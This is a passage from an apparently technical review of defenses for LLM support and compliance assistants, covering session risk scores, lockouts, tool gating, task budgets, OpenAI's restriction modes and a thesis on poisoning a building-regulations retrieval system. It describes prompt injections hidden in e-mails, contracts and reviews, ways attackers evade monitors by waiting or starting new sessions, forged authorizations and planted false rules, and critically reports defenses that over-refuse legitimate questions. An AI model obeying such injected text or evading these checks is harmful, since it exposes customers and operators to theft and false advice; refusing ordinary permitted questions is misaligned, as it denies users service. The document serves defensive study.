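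Patil argues that the flag rate is the rate that matters in practice, since a flag activates the remaining layers. That is reasonable if the other models finish their check before the answer goes out, but much less convincing if staff read the log afterwards. A clerk can write to correct a misleading answer about a permit, but can't take back a disclosed home address. Flagging alone therefore suits a chatbot that only explains things, while one that can pay refunds should also hold the payment.

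### Expiry, escalation and lockout

Other designs react more strongly to a suspicious session, and they differ most in how long the suspicion lasts. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to its users and tools. PRISM records each suspicious event as a risk entry with an expiry time. As the total rises, it first adds a warning to the prompt telling the model not to obey instructions found in fetched material. Above a second threshold it blocks high-risk tools, and above a third it stops the assistant from starting helper agents. Li publishes no values for the thresholds or the expiry time, though operators can set the expiry time themselves.

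CivicShield refuses to answer if its safety classifier fails, whereas PRISM keeps running when its scanner fails and counts the failure as a limited amount of added risk. In tests without a working scanner, this added risk led PRISM to block harmless training material that quoted attacks.

The tests used 80 short, handwritten cases, 44 of them attacks. The full PRISM system blocked 42 of the attacks and 5 of the 36 harmless cases. Without its fixed rules on who may call which tool, it blocked only 24 attacks. Those rules therefore account for much of PRISM's success, and they work the same way however suspicious a session is. Li leaves testing PRISM without the session risk score to future work, so nobody yet knows how much the score or its expiry contributes.

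Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the danger they address Conversational Risk Accumulation, or CRA. A user can assemble something harmful from answers that are each acceptable, so they score the whole conversation:

$$\text{CRA} = 0.35\,S_1 + 0.45\,S_2 + 0.20\,S_3$$

*S*<sub>1</sub> measures how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, *S*<sub>2</sub> measures how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed, and *S*<sub>3</sub> measures whether its refusals are becoming rarer. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a total of 0.45 triggers a warning by default. The team recommends escalating responses. The assistant first asks what the user wants, then adds checks, such as a confirmation or a second proof of identity. Next, a more conservative model takes over. If the risk persists, the session ends.

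The team's benchmark tests the score, not the ladder. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, the formula above flagged two-thirds of the harmless sessions. Because they mentioned more names and places, harmless questions about people such as Marie Curie often scored higher than attempts to build a profile of a private person. A small trained model using the same signals and a few others flagged only 0.8% of harmless sessions at a threshold chosen in the same way. It also ranked human-written attacks above harmless conversations about 92% of the time, although it had trained only on synthetic data.

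GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, separated the attacks in this benchmark perfectly by reading the full transcripts. Mishra and colleagues rule it out because of its cost, its delay and the need to send conversations to another company. They put the cost at about 0.03 cents per session, so the retailer would pay about three dollars a day for 10,000 conversations. The privacy objection is also weaker if the retailer's support bot already runs on an outside company's model. The delay of one to three seconds is a stronger objection, though an operator could run this check only before a refund.

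The strictest rule is in Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*. THRD gives each message a risk rating *R* from 1 to 5 and adds what it knows from the conversation so far:

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{a H^2 + b G^2}$$

*H* is positive if a model has judged the conversation's history unsafe, and *G* is positive if the last answer might help someone do harm. Each is otherwise zero. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each counts. History has its full effect when the current message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and none when it is rated 5. THRD also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive messages. As written, this rule penalizes a conversation whose score is low and steady as well as one that is getting worse.

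A low score leads to a normal answer, a medium score to an answer under safety constraints, and a high score to a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message without checking it. The researchers reason that later messages probably continue the same attack, and that checking them would give the attacker more chances to find wording that works. They say they designed this for settings where a missed attack is worse than a false alarm.

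THRD cut the success rate of two automated multi-message attacks from at least 73% without a defense to between 0.2% and 4.0%. The protected models were small models from 2024, so the improvement is more informative than the exact rates. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose by 2.8 percentage points for both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. Words such as "kill", as in a question about stopping a computer program, caused many of the mistaken refusals.

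XSTest consists of single questions, so these rates don't include the later messages that a lockout blocks. Suppose a bot wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages. In a conversation of ten harmless messages, an ordinary filter blocks 0.1 on average. With a lockout, the same detector blocks 0.53, about five times as many, because each mistake also blocks all the customer's remaining messages.

### One customer under four rules

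In another version of the earlier example, the customer is waiting for a refund on a kettle when she pastes the shop's e-mail about "earlier instructions" into the chat. She first asks where the money is. The detector wrongly flags her second message, which contains the e-mail. She then asks when the shop received the returned kettle, and finally asks for her refund.

| Design | Response to her second message | Question about the return | Refund | When normal service resumes |
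|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivicShield | Answers and logs it | Answers | Can go ahead | It never stopped, but one more detection leads to a block |
| PRISM | Warns the model, or removes tools if the risk is high enough | Answers | Waits if tools are off | When the risk entries expire or staff make an exception |
| CRA | Asks what she wants | Answers | May need a code from her phone | After a period of low risk |
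| THRD | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Not in this conversation |

CivicShield treats her best, as long as only layer 3 detects the e-mail. Layer 2 looks for phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. If it also matches her phrase, the chatbot blocks the message and offers her a clerk. If the chatbot only flags the message, her risk score recovers after about six harmless messages, but her detection count does not. If she later asks whether those "earlier instructions" cancelled her refund and layer 3 detects that message too, the chatbot blocks her.

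PRISM's mildest response, a warning to the model not to follow the e-mail's instructions, suits this mistake well because the customer never wanted the model to follow them. If earlier signals have already raised the total past the next threshold, she can still ask about the return but cannot get her refund. Unless the bot explains that the refund is on hold and for how long, she is likely to keep asking or give up.

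The CRA formula would probably not have flagged her. Drift and less frequent refusals can together add at most 0.375 unless a message is nearly opposite in meaning to the start of the conversation, so without such a message, the score reaches 0.45 only if the assistant has also disclosed sensitive information. The trained version can use an existing detector's verdict, so the false alarm might affect her score. If it did, the chatbot would ask her a question that she can answer in a sentence, and perhaps require a code before the refund. A thief can answer the question just as easily, so the code provides most of the protection.

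If THRD rates the customer's message as high risk, she can't find out whether the kettle arrived. She can open a new chat, but pasting the same e-mail will probably get her locked out again. A thief can do the same, but he knows to change his wording. In a support service, a lockout that ends with the conversation is therefore harder on the honest customer than on the attacker.

### Restoring service after a false alarm

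These designs restore service after some time has passed, after harmless messages, after new evidence, or not at all. New evidence is usually the best basis because only it reliably separates an honest customer from an attacker. A thief can wait half an hour as easily as a customer can, and a program that runs many chats at once can do so more easily.

In the retailer's original example, a flagged conversation has an 8% chance of being an attack, and reduced service is the cheapest response as long as that chance is above about 0.4%. Suppose half the attackers reveal themselves or leave during a quiet period, while every honest customer stays and behaves normally. The chance of an attack falls only to about 4%, so refunds should stay on hold. Suppose instead that the bot sends a code to the phone on file, and 95% of honest customers but only 2% of attackers can enter it. For those who enter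 it, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and the retailer can restore full service at once.

A code doesn't help if the attacker is the account holder, such as a customer who tries to trick the bot into refunding an item she kept. The evidence then has to come from the warehouse's record of the return or from a clerk. In PRISM's procedure for this kind of decision, an operator reviews an exception on a dashboard before applying it. When a clerk finds that an alert was false, the software should delete it from the session's record instead of letting it fade. Otherwise, a second harmless e-mail could still trigger a rule like CivicShield's two-detection limit.

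Automatic recovery of Patil's trust level can fail some honest people. A user gains 0.5 for each message judged harmless and loses 2 for each false alarm, so trust rises on average only if fewer than one in five of the user's messages cause a false alarm. Patil assumes that any reasonable detector achieves this, but the one Shire and Kim tested flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security topics. At that rate, somebody reporting a fraud would lose more trust the longer she explained the problem, so a clerk should take over such conversations.

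The operator also has to deal with the suspicious text itself, because an injected instruction that stays in the prompt can still take effect after the risk score has fallen to zero. PRISM removes suspicious passages from tool results before storing the results. A support bot could similarly start a new session with the order number and verified identity but without the pasted e-mail.

It is also sensible to restore service at a lower score than the one that triggered the restriction. If the refund tool disappears above 0.5 and returns at 0.49, one harmless message can bring it back. Mishra and colleagues recommend waiting for a sustained period of low risk before restoring service, and treating repeated scores just below the threshold as a warning sign. These rules also make honest customers wait longer, so the bot should offer them the code or a clerk in the meantime.

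A compliance assistant has little reason to let a hold expire, because a contract with a hidden instruction stays just as dangerous over time, whatever its author writes later. The hold should stay on the file until a reviewer clears the suspicious clause or the supplier sends a clean version. THRD's permanent refusal is closer to the right rule here than in a support chat, provided it applies only to the document and the reviewer can still ask about other files.

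### The attacker who waits

If a risk score decays, an attacker can wait for it to fall. Patil describes an attacker who spends ten messages on harmless questions, moves gradually toward the target over the next fifteen, and makes the harmful request in the last five. Such an attacker might never reach a threshold, and Patil calls this the hardest case for CivicShield. Patil's defense relies partly on risk building up without decay, but the score in the simulation falls by 0.03 for each harmless message.

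Li also notes that PRISM's defense against gradual escalation depends on the expiry time and the attacker's pace. Suppose each suspicious message adds 10 points, the bot loses its tools at 30, and points expire after half an hour. An attacker could then send two suspicious messages every half hour, or 96 a day, without losing the refund tool. If each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds within a day is 62%. With an expiry time of 24 hours, the attacker gets only two attempts a day, and the chance falls to 2%. But a customer who sets off three false alarms would then lose refunds for a day instead of half an hour, so the longer expiry time is acceptable only if she has a quicker way to clear herself.

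Some of the information the software stores should keep its full weight over time. In the CRA formula, *S*<sub>2</sub> counts what the assistant has already disclosed, and waiting does not make a disclosed address secret again. A user who has obtained someone's name, employer and working hours needs only one more detail, however politely he has behaved since. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest giving older disclosures less weight to save memory, which would let attackers regain some of the advantage of waiting.

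CivicShield's count of detections doesn't fade over time, so waiting doesn't help an attacker whom layer 3 has already caught once. But each session has its own score, so the attacker can send one suspicious message per chat and never trigger the rule about two detections. Starting new sessions also gets around THRD's lockout and any score that ends with the conversation.

The retailer should therefore also count suspicious attempts against whatever the attacker is trying to reach, such as the customer's account or a particular refund. Ten chats with one failed attempt each on the same order would then count as ten attempts. Counting by internet address would be less fair, since a whole office or household may share one. But anyone who knows an order number could send suspicious messages about it until the refund is blocked. Until the account holder has proved her identity, such messages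 should therefore lead only to an extra check on the refund and should not lock her out.

In document review, the patient attacker is a supplier who resubmits a contract with slightly different hidden text after each rejection. Each resubmission is a new file with no history, so the assistant should count suspicious versions by supplier and deal. After the second, a lawyer should compare the drafts before the assistant reads another.

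## Restricting tools and models while the assistant keeps running

An operator can restrict a suspicious session instead of ending it. The operator can make the assistant read-only by removing every tool that changes something, hide the tools that the current task doesn't need, cap what the assistant does over a whole task, or hand the conversation to a different model. Researchers have tested some of these restrictions against attacks, but there is little evidence for read-only mode, the most familiar one.

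### Read-only and search-only modes

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes switching an assistant to a read-only or search-only mode when monitoring software detects unsafe behavior. In read-only mode, the assistant can look at records but can't change them. The software would also quarantine any tool, data source or output linked to the incident until someone had checked it. For more serious cases, the paper suggests pausing the assistant, cutting it off from sensitive resources, or using an irreversible kill switch.

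The main example is a hospital assistant that summarizes patient records and never had permission to change them. If it tries to open the records of patients the clinician isn't treating, the software restricts it further. It can still cite medical guidelines and summarize charts the clinician is allowed to see, but it can't run new queries. A read-only mode wouldn't help, because the harm comes from reading records.

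Khan and colleagues at IBM did not test these modes. They propose 50 to 100 test scenarios and list measures such as the share of injections blocked, but none of these covers how much useful work a restricted assistant can still do. An operator would therefore have to find out how much harm each mode still permits and how much it hinders honest users.

### Hiding tools until the task needs them

If the software removes tools only after an alarm, an attack that raises no alarm can use all of them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). Before every step, RACG selects which tools the model can see, whether or not anything looks suspicious. For example, an assistant that has to summarize an email doesn't need a tool for sending or deleting email. If the software withholds those tools and rejects any call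 to them, hidden instructions in the email can't make the assistant use them.

The operator writes a contract for each tool, listing the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts it establishes, its cost, its risk level and the authorizations it needs. Low-risk tools only read or summarize. Medium-risk tools make changes that are easy to reverse. High-risk tools move money or take actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Sending an email, for example, is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient.

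Before each step, the software does the following:

1. If the task has reached its goal, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, find the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score.
3. Select the tools in that sequence that can run now.
4. Hide any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks an authorization.
5. If this leaves nothing, show the lowest-risk trusted tool that can obtain a missing authorization, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, show no risky tool and ask for a person.

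The score of a sequence π is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \text{risk}(\rho_i)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of tool *i*, ρ<sub>i</sub> is its risk level (0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high), and λ is the weight on risk, which the operator chooses. Suppose every tool has a cost of 1, as in the tests, and a task can be done in two steps with one high-risk and one low-risk tool, or in five steps with only low-risk tools. With λ at 2, the routes score 10 and 5, so the software takes the longer route, which has the lower score. With λ at 0.5, they score 4 and 5, so it takes the shorter route, even though it may then have to hide the high-risk tool for lack of authorization.

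Iyer and Babu first ran a simulation with 182 tasks and 100 tools. A simple program stood in for the language model and obeyed every injected instruction if the tool it called for was visible. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the program had authorization to use it. They tested each method against three differently worded attacks on each of these 80 tasks, 240 in total. In the table, "risky" means medium- or high-risk.

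| What the model could see | Risky tools visible per step | Risky tools shown without authorization, per task | Successful attacks | Steps at which the next needed tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 18% |
| Every tool able to run | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 0% |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 12% |
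| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 6% |

All five methods completed every task when there was no attack, so RACG's missing tools never prevented success. Some of the gaps may just reflect an extra confirmation step. With λ at 0.5, RACG got stuck on the 20 tasks that had a risky shortcut and completed only 89% of all tasks. But attacks failed at every value of λ, because the authorization rule stops them and λ only affects the route. An operator that wants more protection when risk is elevated should therefore require more authorizations instead of raising λ.

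Next, seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-OSS 120B and Amazon's Nova Pro, chose from the visible tools in the 80 harder tasks. With RACG, the tool the attacker wanted was never visible at the moment of attack, and no model called it in 240 attacks per model. With the filter that shows the next tool on the shortest route, the tool was visible in 25% of attacks, and every model called it in 25% of attacks. Iyer and Babu don't report how often a needed tool was missing for the hosted models. With both methods, all seven models completed every task that required an authorized risky action. RACG used about 17% more tokens.

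Seven different models probably had the same 25% rate because of how the test was designed. That is also the share of the harder tasks that had a risky shortcut, and the test software forced models to pick a tool where possible, so some may have had no way to decline. RACG's 0% follows from its design, as it did for ARGUS, so the more informative result is that the models could still finish their work. Iyer and Babu wrote both the tasks and the attacks and haven't yet tried RACG on anyone else's.

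RACG depends on the evidence it accepts as authorization. When attackers could forge that evidence, their success rate rose from 0% to 25%. Some of the benchmark's rules are also loose, such as one that counts reading an email as approval to delete it. A retailer that copied this rule might pay a refund just because its bot had read the request. The authorization should come from something the model can't produce, such as the warehouse's record of the return.

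Iyer and Babu also assume that the user's goal is legitimate, but in a support chat the user may be a thief. If he asks for a password reset, the reset tool is on the shortest route to his goal, and only the authorization rule can stop him. This is why the broken address check at Meta did so much damage. RACG also doesn't check the amount or the account once a refund tool becomes visible.

### Limits on a whole task

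*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) addresses amounts and repeated actions. In one example, a hidden instruction makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission to restart it, so each restart passes inspection, but the service never comes back up. A retailer could lose money the same way through thirty refunds of 20 euros each.

RATION counts several quantities separately over the course of a task and compares each with a limit, rather than giving each action a single risk score. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and sets explicit limits, such as email only to a named recipient, transfers of at most 200 dollars, or no more than three emails in total. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. RATION uses logs of those tasks to list the permitted tools and to set thresholds for the number of tool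 calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens.

During the task, ordinary software with fixed rules checks every proposed call. For each counted quantity *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the amount so far, Δ<sub>i</sub> what the new call would add, and τ<sub>i</sub> the threshold. The call can go ahead if

$$n_i + \Delta_i \le \tau_i$$

The software blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list, and reports the broken rule to the agent. If a call would exceed a threshold taken from past tasks, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 8 calls becomes 12 and then 18, so an agent that persists can continue.

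The mild response suits the way Du and colleagues set the thresholds. Each starts at the 95th percentile of harmless past tasks, so about 5% of similar harmless tasks will exceed it. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% of harmless tasks will exceed at least one. Ending all of those tasks would disrupt harmless work, as blocking on every alert does.

Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, tested RATION on four public collections of tasks and attacks. They used GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the other three. Each cell shows the figure without RATION, followed by the figure with it.

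| Collection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Tool Filter, another defense in the comparison, restricts which tools the agent can use. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks, with or without an attack. With RATION, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 68.3% for the undefended agent, a difference well within the margin of error.

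Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, they cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%, and adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%. The thresholds from past tasks reduced it further to 1.4%, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds stopped no additional attacks. A retailer with little time should start with fixed limits on amounts, recipients and totals.

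On DTap, about one attack in six still succeeded. Attackers who tuned their wording against RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time in the telecom part, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. Most of these successes came from tampering with the tool descriptions given to the model. Restoring trusted copies of the descriptions before each task cut the rate to 1.2%. An operator whose outside suppliers write tool descriptions should do this too.

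RATION needs some changes before it would suit a support bot. It takes its explicit limits from the user's request, which Du and colleagues assume is honest. If a thief asks for a refund to his own card, his card becomes the permitted recipient, so the retailer should take the account and the amount from its order records. A request that matches no known category gets every tool and the highest thresholds, so an attacker can gain more access by making an unusual request. A public-facing bot should give unfamiliar requests fewer tools. The past tasks in the experiments were also harmless and came from the same collections as the test tasks, but a retailer's own logs may contain unnoticed attacks, which would raise the thresholds.

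### How OpenAI restricts its own products

OpenAI restricts its own products in several ways, and its pages state what triggers each restriction and what the user sees. The help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what that setting, introduced in February, now turns off. The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which only warn users. *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI sent some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. For newer models, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes delayed or withheld answers. *Cybersecurity checks* covers companies that use OpenAI's models through the API.

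| Measure | Trigger | What the user loses | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | The user or an administrator turns it on | Live web pages, Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads and some apps | On personal accounts, a label in the message box |
| "Elevated Risk" label | The feature itself, such as internet access for a coding assistant | Nothing | The label and an explanation of the risk |
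| Rerouting to GPT-5.2 | Software detects signs of hacking | The more capable model | A notice in the command-line program and the model's name in the API log |
| Additional safety check | Some requests about cybersecurity or biology | Time, and sometimes the answer | A notice about the check or the withheld content |
| API suspension | Suspicious hacking-related activity passes a threshold | The model, for one user or a whole company | An error code |

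Rerouting to a weaker model makes sense when the harm depends on the model's skill, such as writing code for a break-in. It does little to protect a support bot, because a weaker model with the same refund tool can still issue fraudulent refunds and may be easier to fool. A retailer that wants a fallback model should first remove the tools or limit the model to choosing among answers that staff have written.

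OpenAI acknowledged that its software might reroute legitimate work by mistake. Affected users could report the error, or regain the stronger model by verifying their identity and joining a program for approved security work. In a notice about chats flagged for hacking risk, OpenAI also suggested that GPT-5.5 users rephrase if they thought the flag was wrong, but attackers can rephrase too.

Users may also resent a fallback even when it works as intended. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying users were angry when ChatGPT moved emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model. Some accused the company of switching models secretly. OpenAI later showed GPT-5.6 users a message that explained the delay and let them retry with a faster, less capable model. A support bot should be equally open about restrictions, but it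 needn't reveal which words triggered them.

The API suspensions could make a support bot unavailable if it runs on a model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If the retailer doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, so one person who kept asking the bot for hacking help could cause everyone to lose access. If the retailer does send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only that customer, after warnings and a staff review. OpenAI's advice on appeals mentions a seven-day period, which is a long time for a shop to be without its support bot.

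Users of personal and small-business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is reasonable when the user is the person at risk, although an attacker might talk them into it. A support bot shouldn't offer the same option, because its user may be the attacker.

### A support bot with six tools

Suppose the retailer's bot has six tools, and each of its 10,000 daily conversations mainly needs one of them. Risk is normal when there are no warning signs, elevated when the detector has flagged the conversation, and high when there is strong evidence of an attack, such as several flags followed by wrong entries of the code that the bot sends to the phone number on file. Customers are logged in unless they need a password reset.

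| Tool | Conversations a day | Normal | Elevated | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | 4,000 | All pages | Pages written by staff | Exact quotes from pages written by staff |
| Show an order | 4,000 | The customer's own orders | Status and dates, but no address | A clerk |
| Show account details | 500 | The customer's own details | After a code | A clerk |
| Change a delivery address | 600 | Allowed before dispatch | After a code | A clerk |
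| Pay a refund | 500 | Up to 100 euros, to the original card | After a code, to the original card | A clerk |
| Send a password reset link | 400 | To the e-mail address on file | After a code, to the address on file | A clerk |

If every conversation were at elevated risk, 8,000 of the 10,000 customers would still get an answer without an extra step, and the other 2,000 would need a code. If the bot offered no codes, those 2,000 would not get what they came for. The earlier examples put the cost of blocking a customer at 10 euros, so the average over all conversations would be 2 euros, the same figure they used for the reduced service. If 95% of the 2,000 can enter a code, only 100 still need a clerk, and the average cost falls to 0.10 euros, plus the inconvenience of finding the phone. Flagged conversations probably include more refund requests than average, so the real figures would be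 higher.

The retailer can build this table with RACG's authorization rules. The refund tool might require a login and a record of the returned item at normal risk, a code as well at elevated risk, and also a clerk's approval at high risk. The server has to enforce these conditions regardless of what the model has read. RATION's totals are useful at every risk level. A limit of one refund per returned item would stop the thirty small refunds, including those that no detector flags.

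Treating one conversation as high risk occupies one clerk, but treating the whole service that way would send 6,000 conversations a day to staff. The retailer should therefore do so only when there is evidence of a threat to the whole service, such as the theft of the bot's passwords. If an intruder may control the software that enforces the restrictions, as was possible at Drift, the restrictions in the table offer no protection and the retailer should switch the bot off.

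### When read-only isn't safe

An assistant that can't change anything can still disclose private data or give false advice. This is the main objection to reduced modes, and the two tested methods do little about it. Under RACG's criteria, a tool that shows a customer's address would probably count as low-risk and need no authorization. Under RATION, one extra look at a stranger's order would rarely exceed a threshold.

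The restriction needed to prevent disclosure depends on where the attacker is. In ChatGPT, the attacker is usually an outsider who has to get the data out over the network, so Lockdown Mode can block outgoing requests while letting the assistant keep reading many sources. Even opening a web page sends a request, and the address requested can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Lockdown Mode therefore uses stored copies of pages. This risk also explains why OpenAI advises administrators that read access to a trusted app is less risky than write access but can still supply the data an attacker wants.

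In a support chat, the attacker may be the person typing, and the bot's reply gives him the data directly, so cutting off the network doesn't help. If the order tool accepts any order number, a thief can try numbers until he gets a stranger's address. The privilege rule that David C cites prevents this, provided the retailer's server takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that person's orders. This restriction doesn't affect honest customers, so it should apply at every risk level. Removing the order tool would affect 4,000 conversations a day, eight times as many as removing refunds.

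False advice needs a different remedy. Suppose a fraudster posts a product review with hidden text saying that customers can get refunds only by calling a certain phone number. If the bot reads reviews, it may pass the number on to customers. Taking away its refund tool could make this worse, because the bot would have to send customers elsewhere for refunds. The retailer should stop the bot from reading reviews when risk is elevated and have the software insert the real phone number from a fixed text.

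If the retailer can tell which harms are possible, removing the refund tool is worth doing even though it prevents only theft, because other restrictions can deal with disclosure and bad advice. Otherwise, switching the bot off is safer than restricting it. To restrict the bot, the retailer has to list the harms in advance and test each reduced mode against all of them, and it will probably miss some. OpenAI similarly admits that Lockdown Mode may still leak data through apps that remain on or through unforeseen combinations of features.

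The same mode can also protect someone well against one harm and hardly at all against another. When a lawyer uploads a supplier's contract to ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode makes it much harder for hidden text in the contract to cause her client's information to be sent to the supplier. But the hidden text can still lead ChatGPT to tell her that an unacceptable clause is fine.

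## A building-regulations assistant with poisoned documents

Someone who wants a compliance assistant to approve a bad contract can hide instructions in the contract. They can also poison the document store by adding a false rule to the documents that the assistant checks contracts against. A false rule misleads everyone who asks about it, and a prompt injection detector may miss it because it doesn't need to contain instructions to the model.

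*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measures how well three defenses protect an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. It is a master's thesis, dated November 2026, and covers a single system. Yingyan He pre-registered the main experiment, writing down the hypotheses, tests and pass marks before the first attack, so nobody could lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

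### How a false document reaches an answer

The assistant runs on LightRAG, an open-source program for retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, LightRAG splits the documents, here two official publications, into 850 passages and builds a searchable index. A language model also extracts the things each passage mentions, such as an escape stair, and how they relate to each other. LightRAG stores these in a graph of 12,113 items and 22,751 links with short descriptions. When a question arrives, LightRAG searches both the passages and the graph and adds what it finds to the prompt.

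The answering model treats all this text as evidence and can't reliably tell an official table from a forged one. The attacker in the experiment could add a few documents to the collection but could not change the model, the server or any existing file. A real attacker could do the same with upload rights, or by persuading a staff member to add a fake update. Building guidance is often amended, so a new file may not look suspicious.

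### What the attacks achieved without defenses

He wrote 150 questions from the official text, 93 of them about life safety. One asks for the minimum widths of escape stairs in three situations, and the correct answer is 1,000, 1,100 and 800 mm.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained none of the correct values, gave the attacker's false value, and was not a refusal. The assistant answered each question three times, and the majority decided the result. With five false passages per question, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. The correct values were missing from about 61% of the answers, so many answers were wrong without repeating the attacker's value. An attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 questions, contrary to He's prediction that it would do better than the text attack.

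With one false passage per question, the attack succeeded on 16% of questions in one half of the set and 11% in the other. The search found the false passage every time, and it usually found genuine passages too. Even with five false passages in the store, about seven of the roughly twelve passages the assistant cited per answer were genuine.

The scoring missed another kind of error in a smaller test, where fake amendments changed one value in each of three rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value as the current one, but the scoring counted many as correct because they also gave the real value. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then added that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm, so a designer who read it would use 900 mm.

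The model's confidence didn't help identify wrong answers either. In a later test, He asked the model to rate its own answers from 1 to 5. Only 12% of the top-rated answers to questions under attack were correct. An operator therefore can't protect users by showing only the verdicts the model is sure about.

### Three defenses in eight combinations

The first defense, source filtering, relies on a list of approved files. For each file, the list stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The filter gives every passage that the search finds a score:

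$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{relevance} + \beta \cdot \text{trust} - \gamma \cdot \text{oddness}$$

Trust is 2 if the passage comes from an approved file with a matching hash, and −1 if the filter can't trace it to the list. Oddness rises if, for example, only one of LightRAG's search methods found the passage. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Only the 20 highest-scoring passages go into the prompt.

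Graph checks compare the links in the graph with a table of 145 values copied from the official text and remove any link that contradicts the table. The table covers about half of the questions.

In the last step, a small language model compares each sentence of the answer with the passages it cites and classifies the passages as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. If any sentence is unsupported, the software withholds the answer and tells the user to check the original text.

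He tested all eight on/off combinations of these defenses, but only against the graph attack. The attack targeted 72 of the 150 questions, and the assistant again answered each question three times. The defenses had to cut the attack success rate to 7.9% or less, half the undefended rate.

| Defenses switched on | Correct | Attacker's value | Refused | Otherwise wrong or incomplete | Correct on the 78 other questions |
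|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source filtering | 86% | 2% | 0% | 12% | 92% |
| Graph checks | 45% | 17% | 0% | 38% | 87% |
| Answer checking | 5% | 5% | 72% | 19% | 15% |
| Source and graph | 84% | 2% | 1% | 13% | 91% |
| Source and answer | 19% | 0% | 77% | 4% | 32% |
| Graph and answer | 7% | 5% | 69% | 20% | 18% |
| All three | 17% | 0% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

The four middle columns describe the questions under attack, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding. The last column gives clean accuracy.

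Six of the seven defended versions met the security target. The version with only graph checks failed, partly because it left the false passages in the prompt. All four versions with answer checking met the target by refusing 69–80% of the questions under attack, and they lost 58–74 points of clean accuracy. Two later runs, which corrected faults in the defenses, showed the same pattern.

### Why a zero attack rate means little without the refusal rate

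With all three defenses on, He's assistant refused most questions. It answered only one in five of the questions under attack and refused 73% of the questions that nobody had attacked. No attack succeeded, but an assistant that refuses every question would also have an attack success rate of zero. Of the answers it gave to questions under attack, 82% were correct. A supplier could make the assistant look excellent by publishing only the attack success rate and this accuracy figure.

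Compared with source filtering alone, the full defense gave 8 fewer wrong or incomplete answers to untouched questions but refused 164 more, or about 20 extra refusals for each error avoided. If looking up an answer by hand costs 10 euros, each avoided error costs about 200 euros. That is reasonable for a question like the width of an escape stair, which a specialist should confirm anyway, but too much where a mistake costs little to correct.

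Answer checking did so badly partly because LightRAG cites whole files rather than paragraphs. The checker therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm it. In the main run, the checker never found a contradiction, and every refusal came after it judged that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the answer. The result is therefore evidence against this version of answer checking, and a version that matched each sentence to its source paragraph might refuse far less often.

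Even a better checker would help only after something else had kept false documents out, because it tests whether an answer agrees with its evidence, and that evidence may include false documents. When source filtering was off, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a false passage.

Source filtering did much better, but the test was easy because every genuine document was on the approved list and no false one was. The filter could separate them without checking whether a passage was true. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, a document's source also revealed perfectly whether it was false, so they did not count source-based results as detection. In practice, somebody might approve a forged file by mistake, and the filter would then treat it as fully trusted.

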